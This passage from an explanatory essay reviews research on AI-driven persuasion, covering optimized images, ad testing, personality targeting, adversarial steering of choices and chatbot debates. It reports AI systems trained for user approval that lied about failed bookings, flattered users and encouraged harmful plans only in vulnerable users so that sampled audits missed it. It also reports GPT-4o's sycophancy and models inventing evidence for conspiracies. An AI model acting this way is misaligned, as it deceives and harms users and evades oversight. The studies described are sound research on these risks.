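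1. Three AI judges compare the versions and explain what would have made them choose the loser. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and the program ignores any judge whose choice depends on the order.
2. A language model turns the explanations into several new sets of editing instructions for the losing version.
3. The image editor carries them out, and the best result challenges the winner.
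4. The contest ends when the judges are about evenly divided, or after 30 rounds. On average it took about 17.

All the judges were copies of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the loop used no human preferences. Cherep and colleagues also tried two other search methods.

The researchers told the editor to keep the product, building or person unchanged. To check, they asked people to match the originals with the final versions. Two people judged each pair, and both got it wrong for only 11 of 400 pairs, 10 of which were pictures of job applicants. But this test only shows that the item is still recognizable, so a house would pass even if the editor had added a swimming pool to the garden.

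To analyze the choices, Cherep and colleagues treat each picture as having a hidden level of appeal, U. The probability of choosing picture A over picture B depends on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

If the two are equally appealing, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

In the first human study, 64 people each made 30 choices between pictures at different stages of editing. Nine AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did a similar task. The table gives the average chance that a picture was chosen over pictures at the other two stages. A chance of 50% would mean editing made no difference. The ranges cover the three search methods and, for AI, the nine models.

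| Who chose | Original | After one edit | After optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29–30% | 56–62% | 62–68% |
| AI models | 22–34% | 50–61% | 65–76% |

These effects are large compared with those of invisible perturbations. When people chose between an original picture and an optimized one, they picked the optimized one 66% of the time for products, 72% for hotels, 76% for houses and 83% for job applicants. In the choice model, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.7 for products and 1.6 for applicants. But people saw no prices, reviews or résumés, so they could judge only by the pictures. In a real booking, differences in price would also affect the choice, and the study doesn't show how much of the lead would remain.

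Most of the gain for people came from the first edit, before any optimization. Optimization then added 13 percentage points with one method, but the changes with the other two were too small to be statistically significant. For AI models, optimization added 6 to 24 points.

A second study with 50 people suggests that much of the later optimization matched the AI judges' preferences more than people's. When choosing between pictures optimized by the three methods, the AI models picked those from the weakest method only 13 to 31% of the time. People picked them 51% of the time and showed no clear preference among the methods. The study was too small to detect slight preferences, but large enough to detect one as strong as the AI models'.

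Cherep and colleagues used another AI system to summarize what the winning edits had in common:

- Hotels gained plants, velvet armchairs, marble tables, warm lighting and well-dressed guests.
- Houses appeared at sunset with lit windows and lush gardens. Some gained pools, patios or fire pits, and others lost power lines and parked cars.
- Job applicants got business suits, office backgrounds, closer framing and smiles.
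- Products moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms or outdoor scenes, with golden light, props and human hands. Some opened to show their contents, such as cash and credit cards.

An estate agent or advertising photographer would recognize nearly all of these. When the researchers wrote the lessons as instructions and applied them in a single edit, the AI models slightly preferred the new pictures of job applicants to the optimized ones, and the new pictures of hotels and houses did almost as well as the optimized ones. The general instructions worked poorly for products, but separate instructions for each type of product worked better.

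In a third study, an AI tried to even out irrelevant differences in presentation between original and optimized pictures, and 40 people then chose between them. After three rounds of these edits, people chose the optimized version 50 to 58% of the time, depending on the type of picture. The edits removed most of the optimized pictures' advantage, partly by giving the originals some of the same improvements.

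### Seeing, liking and inferring

A picture can affect a choice by changing what people see, how much they like it, or what they believe about the thing it shows. Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw by altering a picture of one animal so that people reported another. A sunset behind a hotel may make people like the hotel more, as in evaluative conditioning. A photo of a house with a pool in the garden gives buyers a reason to believe that the house has a pool.

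*Visual Persuasion* cannot show how much of its effect came from liking and how much from inference, because the winning edits usually changed several things at once. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits added real advantages, which a sensible person would take into account. Someone who prefers a house because an edit gave it a pool may be reasoning well from a false picture. Lighting can also carry information, since a hotel room that looks dark in a photograph may well be dark in real life.

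The differences between the four types of picture suggest that much of the effect came from inference. Editing had the most effect on job applicants, whose clothes and expression an employer can use to judge how they would present themselves at work. It had the least effect on products, where many of the edits only put the same object in a more attractive scene. If pleasant surroundings were enough, products should have gained more. But the product pictures came from an online store's catalog, so they may also have had less room for improvement.

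A better experiment would change only the sunset for some people and only the pool for others, then tell half of each group which part of the picture was fake. If people chose the house because they believed it had a pool, the correction should remove most of the effect. If they liked the sunset, they might still prefer the house after learning that the sky was fake.

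## What does optimization add to small effects?

A feedback loop can exploit an effect that nobody understands, just as an advertiser can sell a house without knowing whether the pool or the sunset attracted the buyer. This is the best reason to worry about AI persuasion even though behavioral priming failed. Psychologists tested cues based on theory, usually on a few dozen students at a time. A large platform can test thousands of variants on millions of people without any theory, so it might find triggers that psychologists never thought to look for.

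How much it can gain depends on how much the variants really differ and how accurately it can measure them.

### How much a search can find

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 versions of an advertisement. Some work better than others, and the standard deviation of their true effects is t, the spread. A test measures each effect with a standard error s, the typical size of the error due to chance. With n people per variant, s is about 1/√n standard deviations, or 0.05 for 400 people and 0.005 for 40,000. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves, the variant that looks best has an expected true advantage over the average variant of

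3.24 × t² / √(t² + s²)

The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The measured results have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), so the winner will appear to beat the average by 3.24√(t² + s²). Only t² / (t² + s²) of this lead is real, so the expected real lead is 3.24t² / √(t² + s²).

If the variants' true effects have a spread of 0.02 SD, the winner of a test with 400 people per variant has an expected true advantage of 0.024 SD over the average variant. On an evenly split choice, that would persuade about 1 extra person in 100. With 40,000 people per variant, the expected advantage is 0.063 SD, or 2 to 3 extra people in 100.

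If the variants are all equally good, t is 0 and the search gains nothing. But in the smaller test the winner will still appear about 0.16 SD better than average, and a marketer could easily think the AI had found a powerful trigger.

Testing more variants has limited benefit because it requires either more people or fewer people per variant. The larger test already needs 40 million people. If the system divided them among a million variants, each would get only 40 people, and the winner's expected advantage would fall to about 0.012 SD. Dropping weak variants early would waste fewer people, but the system would still have to choose between testing more variants and measuring each one better.

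The formula can badly understate the danger if a few variants are far stronger than the rest. Suppose one variant in 1,000 has an effect of 0.3 SD and the others have none. The spread is then less than 0.01 SD, and with 400 people per variant the formula predicts a gain of about 0.006 SD. But 0.3 SD is six times the typical error of 0.05 SD, so the search will almost always find a strong variant if the batch contains one. The batch has a 63% chance of containing one, so the expected gain is about 0.19 SD, more than 30 times the formula's prediction.

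The formula also covers only one round. If each new batch varied as much around the last winner as the first batch did around the average, ten rounds with 400 people per variant would produce a total gain of 0.24 SD. This estimate is optimistic, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. In *Visual Persuasion*, for example, most of the gain among people came from the first edit.

### How much real ads differ

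Political campaigns provide some of the best evidence on the size of the spread. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had access to every experiment, so the campaigns could not leave out the unsuccessful ones.

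The average ad changed people's voting intentions, measured immediately afterward, by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points for races below the presidency and 0.8 points for the presidential race. The true effects of different ads had standard deviations of 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the lower 2020 races and 0.3 in the presidential race. The article gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. An evenly split vote has a standard deviation of 50 points, so these spreads equal 0.028, 0.01 and 0.006 SD. The table shows the formula's predictions for the ad that appears most effective among 1,000 whose true effects vary by that much.

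| Ads | Spread (t) | Gain with 400 people per ad | Gain with 40,000 people per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 races | 0.028 SD | 0.044 SD (2.2 points) | 0.089 SD (4.5 points) |
| 2020, below the presidency | 0.010 SD | 0.006 SD (0.3 points) | 0.029 SD (1.4 points) |
| 2020, presidential | 0.006 SD | 0.002 SD (0.1 points) | 0.015 SD (0.7 points) |

These campaigns tested only about four ads per experiment. On average, the best of four ads is about one standard deviation better than the mean, while the best of 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations better. An AI that wrote 1,000 equally varied ads could therefore roughly triple what a campaign gains from testing, if the tests were perfect. But the average experiment had about 3,400 participants, so testing 1,000 ads would leave only three or four people for each.

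The gains would also be much smaller in a real campaign, where people see an ad among many other things and vote weeks later. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in the field are about a hundredth as large as in surveys, 0.015 points on average instead of 1.51. At that rate, even the 4.5 points in the table would shrink to about 0.045 points, or 450 votes per million. Testing may still be worthwhile for a campaign that can show its best ad to millions of people. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, it often made sense for a campaign to spend more than 10% of its media budget on experiments. Such testing benefits rich campaigns most because they can show the winning ad to more people.

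Theories about what makes an ad persuasive were a poor guide to which ads worked in the study by Hewitt and colleagues. They checked whether ads worked better if they were negative, gave new facts, aroused anger or enthusiasm, or featured testimonials, and found at best limited support for any of these ideas. Fitted after the fact, all the features together explained 32% of the differences in how well ads worked in 2018 and 39% in the lower 2020 races, but none in the presidential race. Features that predicted success in 2018 also failed to do so in 2020. A system that tests ads without a theory therefore has a real advantage over a consultant who relies on one, but it would have to keep testing, because features that work in one election may not work in the next.

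The spread in effects across ads reflects everything that makes one ad better than another, such as a stronger argument or a more relevant issue, so automatic associations presumably account for only part of it.

Earlier experiments also found no exceptional ads. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. According to corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the average ad changed a candidate's rating by 0.056 points on a five-point scale. It changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that could be due to chance. The largest change in a rating was 0.43 points, which may be partly luck because it was the largest result from 59 experiments.

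### Ads trained on clicks

Meta's experiment with AI-written ad text, the clearest field test of a machine that learns from responses, used historical tests in which advertisers had varied the text of an ad and kept the picture the same. Meta trained one model to predict which text in a pair had drawn more clicks, then trained a second model to write text that the first would score highly. (It had to add a penalty for length, because the writing model tended to go on too long.)

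For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either a model trained with reinforcement learning or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports that the first model raised the click-through rate by 6.7% relative to the second, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. That is about two extra clicks per 1,000 views, or 0.012 SD. The 6.7% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from less than 1% to about 13%.

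For a company that sells as much advertising as Meta, a 6.7% gain is large. But the comparison was with another AI model, so the result does not show how either model would compare with human writers. Meta trained on clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which it found too rare and noisy to use. Some of the gain may have come from the extra variants that advertisers created.

This was also a weak version of the loop. The model was small even for 2024, advertisers had to approve every text, and training used a single batch of old data. A system that learned continually from its own ads could try kinds of text that no advertiser had written. It would probably do better, though this experiment doesn't show by how much.

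Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared ads written by AI with ads written by human experts. When the ads were tailored to personality, 400 people preferred the AI's versions 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. In a second study, the ads used general appeals, such as expert authority, popularity or scarcity, and 800 people preferred the AI's versions 59.1% of the time. Participants who correctly identified an ad as AI-made were less likely to choose it.

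A capable AI made these ads without any feedback on how people responded. People's explanations suggest they liked its more aspirational messages and how its pictures fitted the story. Preferring one ad to another is also much easier than deciding to buy something, so the 59.1% figure is weak evidence of an effect on sales.

### Does it help to know the person?

An average effect can be small because a message works well on some people and badly on others. In that case, an AI system could gain much more by sending each person the version that works best on them than by sending everyone the version that works best on average.

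The best-known field evidence comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They guessed people's personalities from their Facebook likes. For example, liking "Making People Laugh" suggested an extravert, and liking "Stargate" an introvert. They then showed women ads for a beauty retailer designed for extraverts or for introverts. Women whose ad matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women whose ad didn't.

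The campaign reached 3.1 million women but produced only 390 purchases, about 15 per 100,000 women when the ad was matched and 10 when it wasn't. Matching made no difference to clicks. In a second study, matching an ad for a crossword app to people's openness to new experiences made them 1.31 times as likely to install it, mainly because it affected people low in openness.

Both studies compared matched ads with mismatched ones, so the differences they found include both the benefit of sending the right ad and the harm of sending the wrong one. A third study made a comparison more useful to advertisers, between a puzzle game's standard ad ("Ready? FIRE!") and a calmer one for an introverted audience. The calmer ad raised installs by about 15%. That increase may be partly because the calmer ad was better in general, not just for introverts, although Matz and colleagues offer some evidence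 against this.

Dean Eckles and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2018. Facebook's algorithm chooses which people within an audience see each ad, so the groups may have differed in more than the ad they saw. The reported ages and genders did vary between ads. *The A/B Test Deception* (Braun and Schwartz, 2021) shows that this can even reverse a result. Suppose ad A sells to 4% of keen shoppers and 1% of other users, while ad B sells to 3% and 0.5%. Ad A sells better in both groups. But if 80% of the people shown A are other users and 80% of those shown B are keen shoppers, A will sell to 1.6% of its viewers and B to 2.5%.

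An advertiser who only wants sales on that platform may not care why one ad sells more than another. But anyone testing whether personality-matched words persuade people will find the problem hard to fix, because the platform chooses viewers using information it does not share. An AI trained on past ad results might also learn which texts Facebook had shown to eager buyers rather than which texts were persuasive.

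Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers disagree about how much responses differ. In the 2016 ad experiments, Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally.

Tailoring also makes the search harder. If a system tests each variant on 40,000 people and picks the best one for each of 100 personality types, it has only 400 people of each type per variant. When the variants' true effects have a spread of 0.02 SD, the expected gain falls from 0.063 to 0.024 SD. To make up for this, variants would have to differ about 1.7 times as much in their effects on each type as in their average effects. A good statistical model can reduce the loss by pooling data from similar types, but it first has to estimate which types are similar.

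Standard questionnaires may add little to predictions of how persuasive people find an image. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) had 2,521 Koreans rate how strongly 28,454 pictures motivated them to follow advice such as "Do not smoke". The predictions of a model given no information about the viewer's psychology had a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings. Adding the viewer's values raised it to 0.25, and adding personality traits left it about the same. The advice itself mattered much more. Pictures advising drivers to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19 out of 10, and pictures advising people to do squats averaged 1.70.

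Kim and colleagues also report correlations as high as 0.95 between personality traits and responses to particular strategies. These are presumably correlations between group averages, since traits that predicted individual responses that well would have improved the model far more. Better data, such as a long history of someone's conversations, might also reveal more than a short questionnaire.

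Results from newer experiments with language models differ on how much tailoring helps. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's personalized messages were more influential than its general ones, in studies with a total of 1,788 people. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, report that political ads matched to personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

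But in a 2024 experiment with 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. The tailored messages changed opinions by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Meguellati and colleagues cite two more studies in which tailored messages did little better than a well-written general one. That may explain much of the disagreement over tailoring, because it will look more useful when the general message is weak.

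### Steering a series of choices

So far, the system has sent one message and counted one response. It may gain more by adapting to each person over many steps. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan demonstrated this with simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

In one game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right, and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if their choice paid off. Before each choice, an AI "adversary" decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not give that square more rewards.

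Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played without an adversary. The adversary then practiced against this imitation many thousands of times, which would have been impractical with real people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50%.

The adversary started by rewarding the target square until the player settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them. If the player strayed from the target, it briefly rewarded the target more often. With players who tended to alternate, it waited until they had tried the other square without success, then assigned a reward to that square just as they switched back to the target.

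This effect is far larger than any that the searches for a better ad produced, but the players chose reasonably. The target square really had produced a reward more often when they chose it, and they had no other information. The adversary controlled what they experienced and so exploited their ability to learn from it.

The other games show that the adversary's ability to steer people depends on the task. When it arranged the order of symbols in a reaction test to cause mistakes, people made 11.7 errors on average instead of 9.5. In an investment game, players could give the adversary money, which the experimenter tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned generous amounts at first to build trust, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. An adversary trained to be fair narrowed the gap between its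 earnings and the player's.

The adversary also needed an accurate model of people. In simulations with a model that imitated human players, the adversary trained on human data got the model to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with only 58% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm.

An app that decides when to offer discounts, or a companion chatbot that decides when to give praise, has some of the same control. But users can compare prices elsewhere, talk to friends or stop using the product, while the players could only choose between two squares, with only a penny at stake.

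### Rewarding a system for approval

Many AI systems already receive feedback in the form of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to please them:

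- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.
- It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if those users would approve.
- It left out the risks when users were unsure about trying something harmful and would later be glad they had.

In the conversations that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful plans, but gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect it.

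Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the behavior, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led the model to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

The simulated users made this easier. Other language models played them, and the background text for the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people give less obvious clues. Simulated users also limit what a search can discover, because a language model may lack some of the automatic responses people have. These experiments show that training for approval can produce lies and flattery, but they could not have revealed an unknown psychological trigger that works only on people.

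In 2025 Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern when they trained language models to compete for sales, votes and social media engagement from simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14%, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation.

Feedback from real users has had a similar effect on a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. The flattery was obvious, and users quickly began posting examples online.

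## When chatbots change minds, are associations doing the work?

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a chatbot can also change someone's mind by arguing. In experiments, these conversations have produced larger effects than political ads or pleasant pictures usually do. If the arguments cause the effects, AI persuasion depends little on automatic associations. But if people are responding to how the conversation sounds or feels, chatbots may be exploiting automatic responses far more successfully than priming researchers did.

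### AI against champion debaters

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no average difference in persuasiveness between messages from language models and people (g = 0.02), though results varied widely between studies. Recent chatbots are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations.

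In three of these, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them perform well, the researchers let them choose the proposals, paid them for about eight hours of research, let them practice on real participants, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

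| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

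Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Slowing the AI down

To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers first tried to make the humans more persuasive. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

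The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limited version's replies were about 55 words long and took about 92 seconds. These limits eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

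Participants who talked with the limited AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less than those who talked with the full version, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. The gaps in enjoyment and feeling understood were only about half as large. Participants also found the limited version more human, so seeming human can't explain why the full version was more persuasive.

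The full AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so those words did not explain its advantage.

This is good evidence that AI needs to write quickly and at length to beat experts, but weaker evidence that the number of facts explains its advantage, because the handicap changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. The number of claims also doesn't explain the tie well. If 54% more claims meant about 1.6 extra, the coached debaters made between four and five per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI that made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better, or people gave more weight to a fact from someone who seemed human.

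### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), directly tested many possible sources of persuasive power. In it, 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models.

| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
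| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising reply at each turn, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies the same way in the leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.4 |

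Some techniques that rely more on sympathy than evidence did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. They included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

The reply-selection method is a feedback loop like the ones advertisers use. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the model scored at least 12 possible replies, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. In the open-source models, this method added about 1.15 factual claims per conversation, although the researchers had not set it to favor facts and it could have favored a soothing tone or evocative words instead.

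Those claims probably explain only a small part of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 of the 2.3 points in the table, or roughly a seventh. This is a rough calculation because the 0.3 comes from comparing different instructions given to the models. The rest of the gain could come from better arguments, clearer writing or some unidentified cue.

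Chatbots also tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would change opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

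*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which customized messages and chatbot conversations persuaded people no better than a single basic argument. This fits the small benefit of personalization, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more facts always persuade people more.

### Promoting conspiracy theories

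If chatbots change minds by presenting evidence, false evidence should also change minds, as long as people can't check it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it.

A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The standard version was about as persuasive as the unsafeguarded one in both directions. About 23% of its claims in favor of conspiracies were false.

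Telling the model to use only accurate information cut the gain in belief to 4.6 points, while arguing against conspiracies worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory and sometimes argued against it. When it complied, its effect was still only 64% of the standard model's. It could mislead people without lying, for example by mentioning suspicious facts and leaving out the innocent explanation.

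Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points when allowed to invent evidence. Claude had the largest effect, even though a smaller share of its claims were false (41%, compared with more than 80% for the other two). GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Someone who accepts an invented document as proof may be reasoning well from a false premise, like the buyer who wants the house with the fake swimming pool. The effect of corrections supports this interpretation. In the first experiment, the AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. The illusory truth effect would predict some lasting increase because the claims had become more familiar. But the correction came immediately and people learned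 that the AI had misled them, so a later correction might work less well.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. After the AI argued against a conspiracy, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the conspiracy raised that proportion by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

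*Just the facts* tested more directly whether evidence is necessary by having 1,297 people discuss conspiracy beliefs with one of eight versions of GPT-4. The chatbot reduced belief even when its replies were concise or when people knew it was trying to change their minds. The only version that failed to reduce belief was instructed to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

### Getting people to act

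Facts explain changes in opinion better than changes in behavior. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

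The AI was told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but the experiment did not test whether those facts caused its success. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did compare strategies. Conversations with chatbots made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue produced some of the largest changes in opinion but the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies produced the largest increase in signatures, 23.7 points.

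The other strategies included arousing emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, asking for small commitments first, and encouraging people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts. The last resembles the "be a voter" experiment, but uses a whole conversation instead of a single noun.

Strategies based on very different theories had similar effects, so the results don't show that emotional or automatic triggers take over when people act. A simpler explanation is that much of the effect came from being asked directly by a chatbot that could answer questions. The additional signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot, like the diet poster in the butcher's shop, helped people do something they already favored.

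The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. However, they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, and all of them increased signatures by fairly similar amounts, so the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation.

### Voices, faces and labels

Researchers can test for automatic responses more directly by keeping the argument the same and changing who seems to be making it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people. The researchers called it either an AI tool or a human expert, and varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Neither change made a significant difference, so people were not simply deferring to a machine.

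In a study published in *PNAS* in late 2026, Ethan Busby and colleagues tested whether an AI's voice affects how persuasive it is. About 4,300 Americans talked on the phone with an AI that tried to change their views on spending on either national defense or aid to the poor. Some heard a male-sounding voice and others a female-sounding one. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the voice made no meaningful difference to persuasion.

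Earlier experiments found that voters tended to prefer candidates with deeper voices. The results may differ because people judging a candidate by voice have little else to go on, whereas the callers gave people arguments. The research group's own summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, does report that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. That would be an effect of automatic associations, but because the finding concerns particular combinations of voice and position, it needs independent replication.

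The sex of a voice may also be the wrong feature to test. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) reports research in which voice cloning and similar voices increased persuasion.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) tested more obvious cues in conversations about sustainable products. People talked with an avatar of a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or a generic person, or typed to a text chatbot. Immediately afterward, people in all four avatar groups made more sustainable choices than those who used the text chatbot, but the avatar groups did not differ significantly from one another. Fame and the associations of a whale seem to have added little. The avatars' advantage over text could come from the face, the voice or the easier conversation.

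*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) gives a clearer example of a social cue aiding persuasion. In the study, a second AI listened to the same arguments as the participant. When this AI agreed first, especially after friendly small talk, participants changed their attitudes more. When it disagreed, they changed them less than when it was absent. Conformity can be automatic, but another listener's agreement can also seem like evidence that an argument is good.

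### The number of arguments as a cue

Facts could themselves work as a cue. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people who hear a message either examine its arguments (the central route) or rely on simple signs of quality, such as an expert's endorsement or a large number of arguments (the peripheral route). *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on such signs agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

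When a chatbot makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, the number of claims could make its case feel strong. People would see every claim without noticing this effect. If they also did not intend to judge the case by the number of claims, their response would be an automatic association.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. Each fact might add a little to the case, or more facts might improve the chance of including the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. The number of facts might also persuade people by itself. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones in their experiments, but that is compatible with all three explanations, because even someone who weighs each claim carefully can't tell that a plausible statistic is invented.

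Other evidence weakly suggests that chatbots persuade through content. The concise chatbot in *Just the facts* still persuaded people, although a short reply can contain several facts. Opinions that people form without much thought also tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. After several months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of theirs, though the human figure is very imprecise. However, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that people usually take the peripheral route because it requires less effort.

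An older experiment suggests how to separate the explanations. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine ad with strong or weak arguments and with either sports celebrities or ordinary people as endorsers. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who felt involved with the product, and the endorsers mattered more to those who did not.

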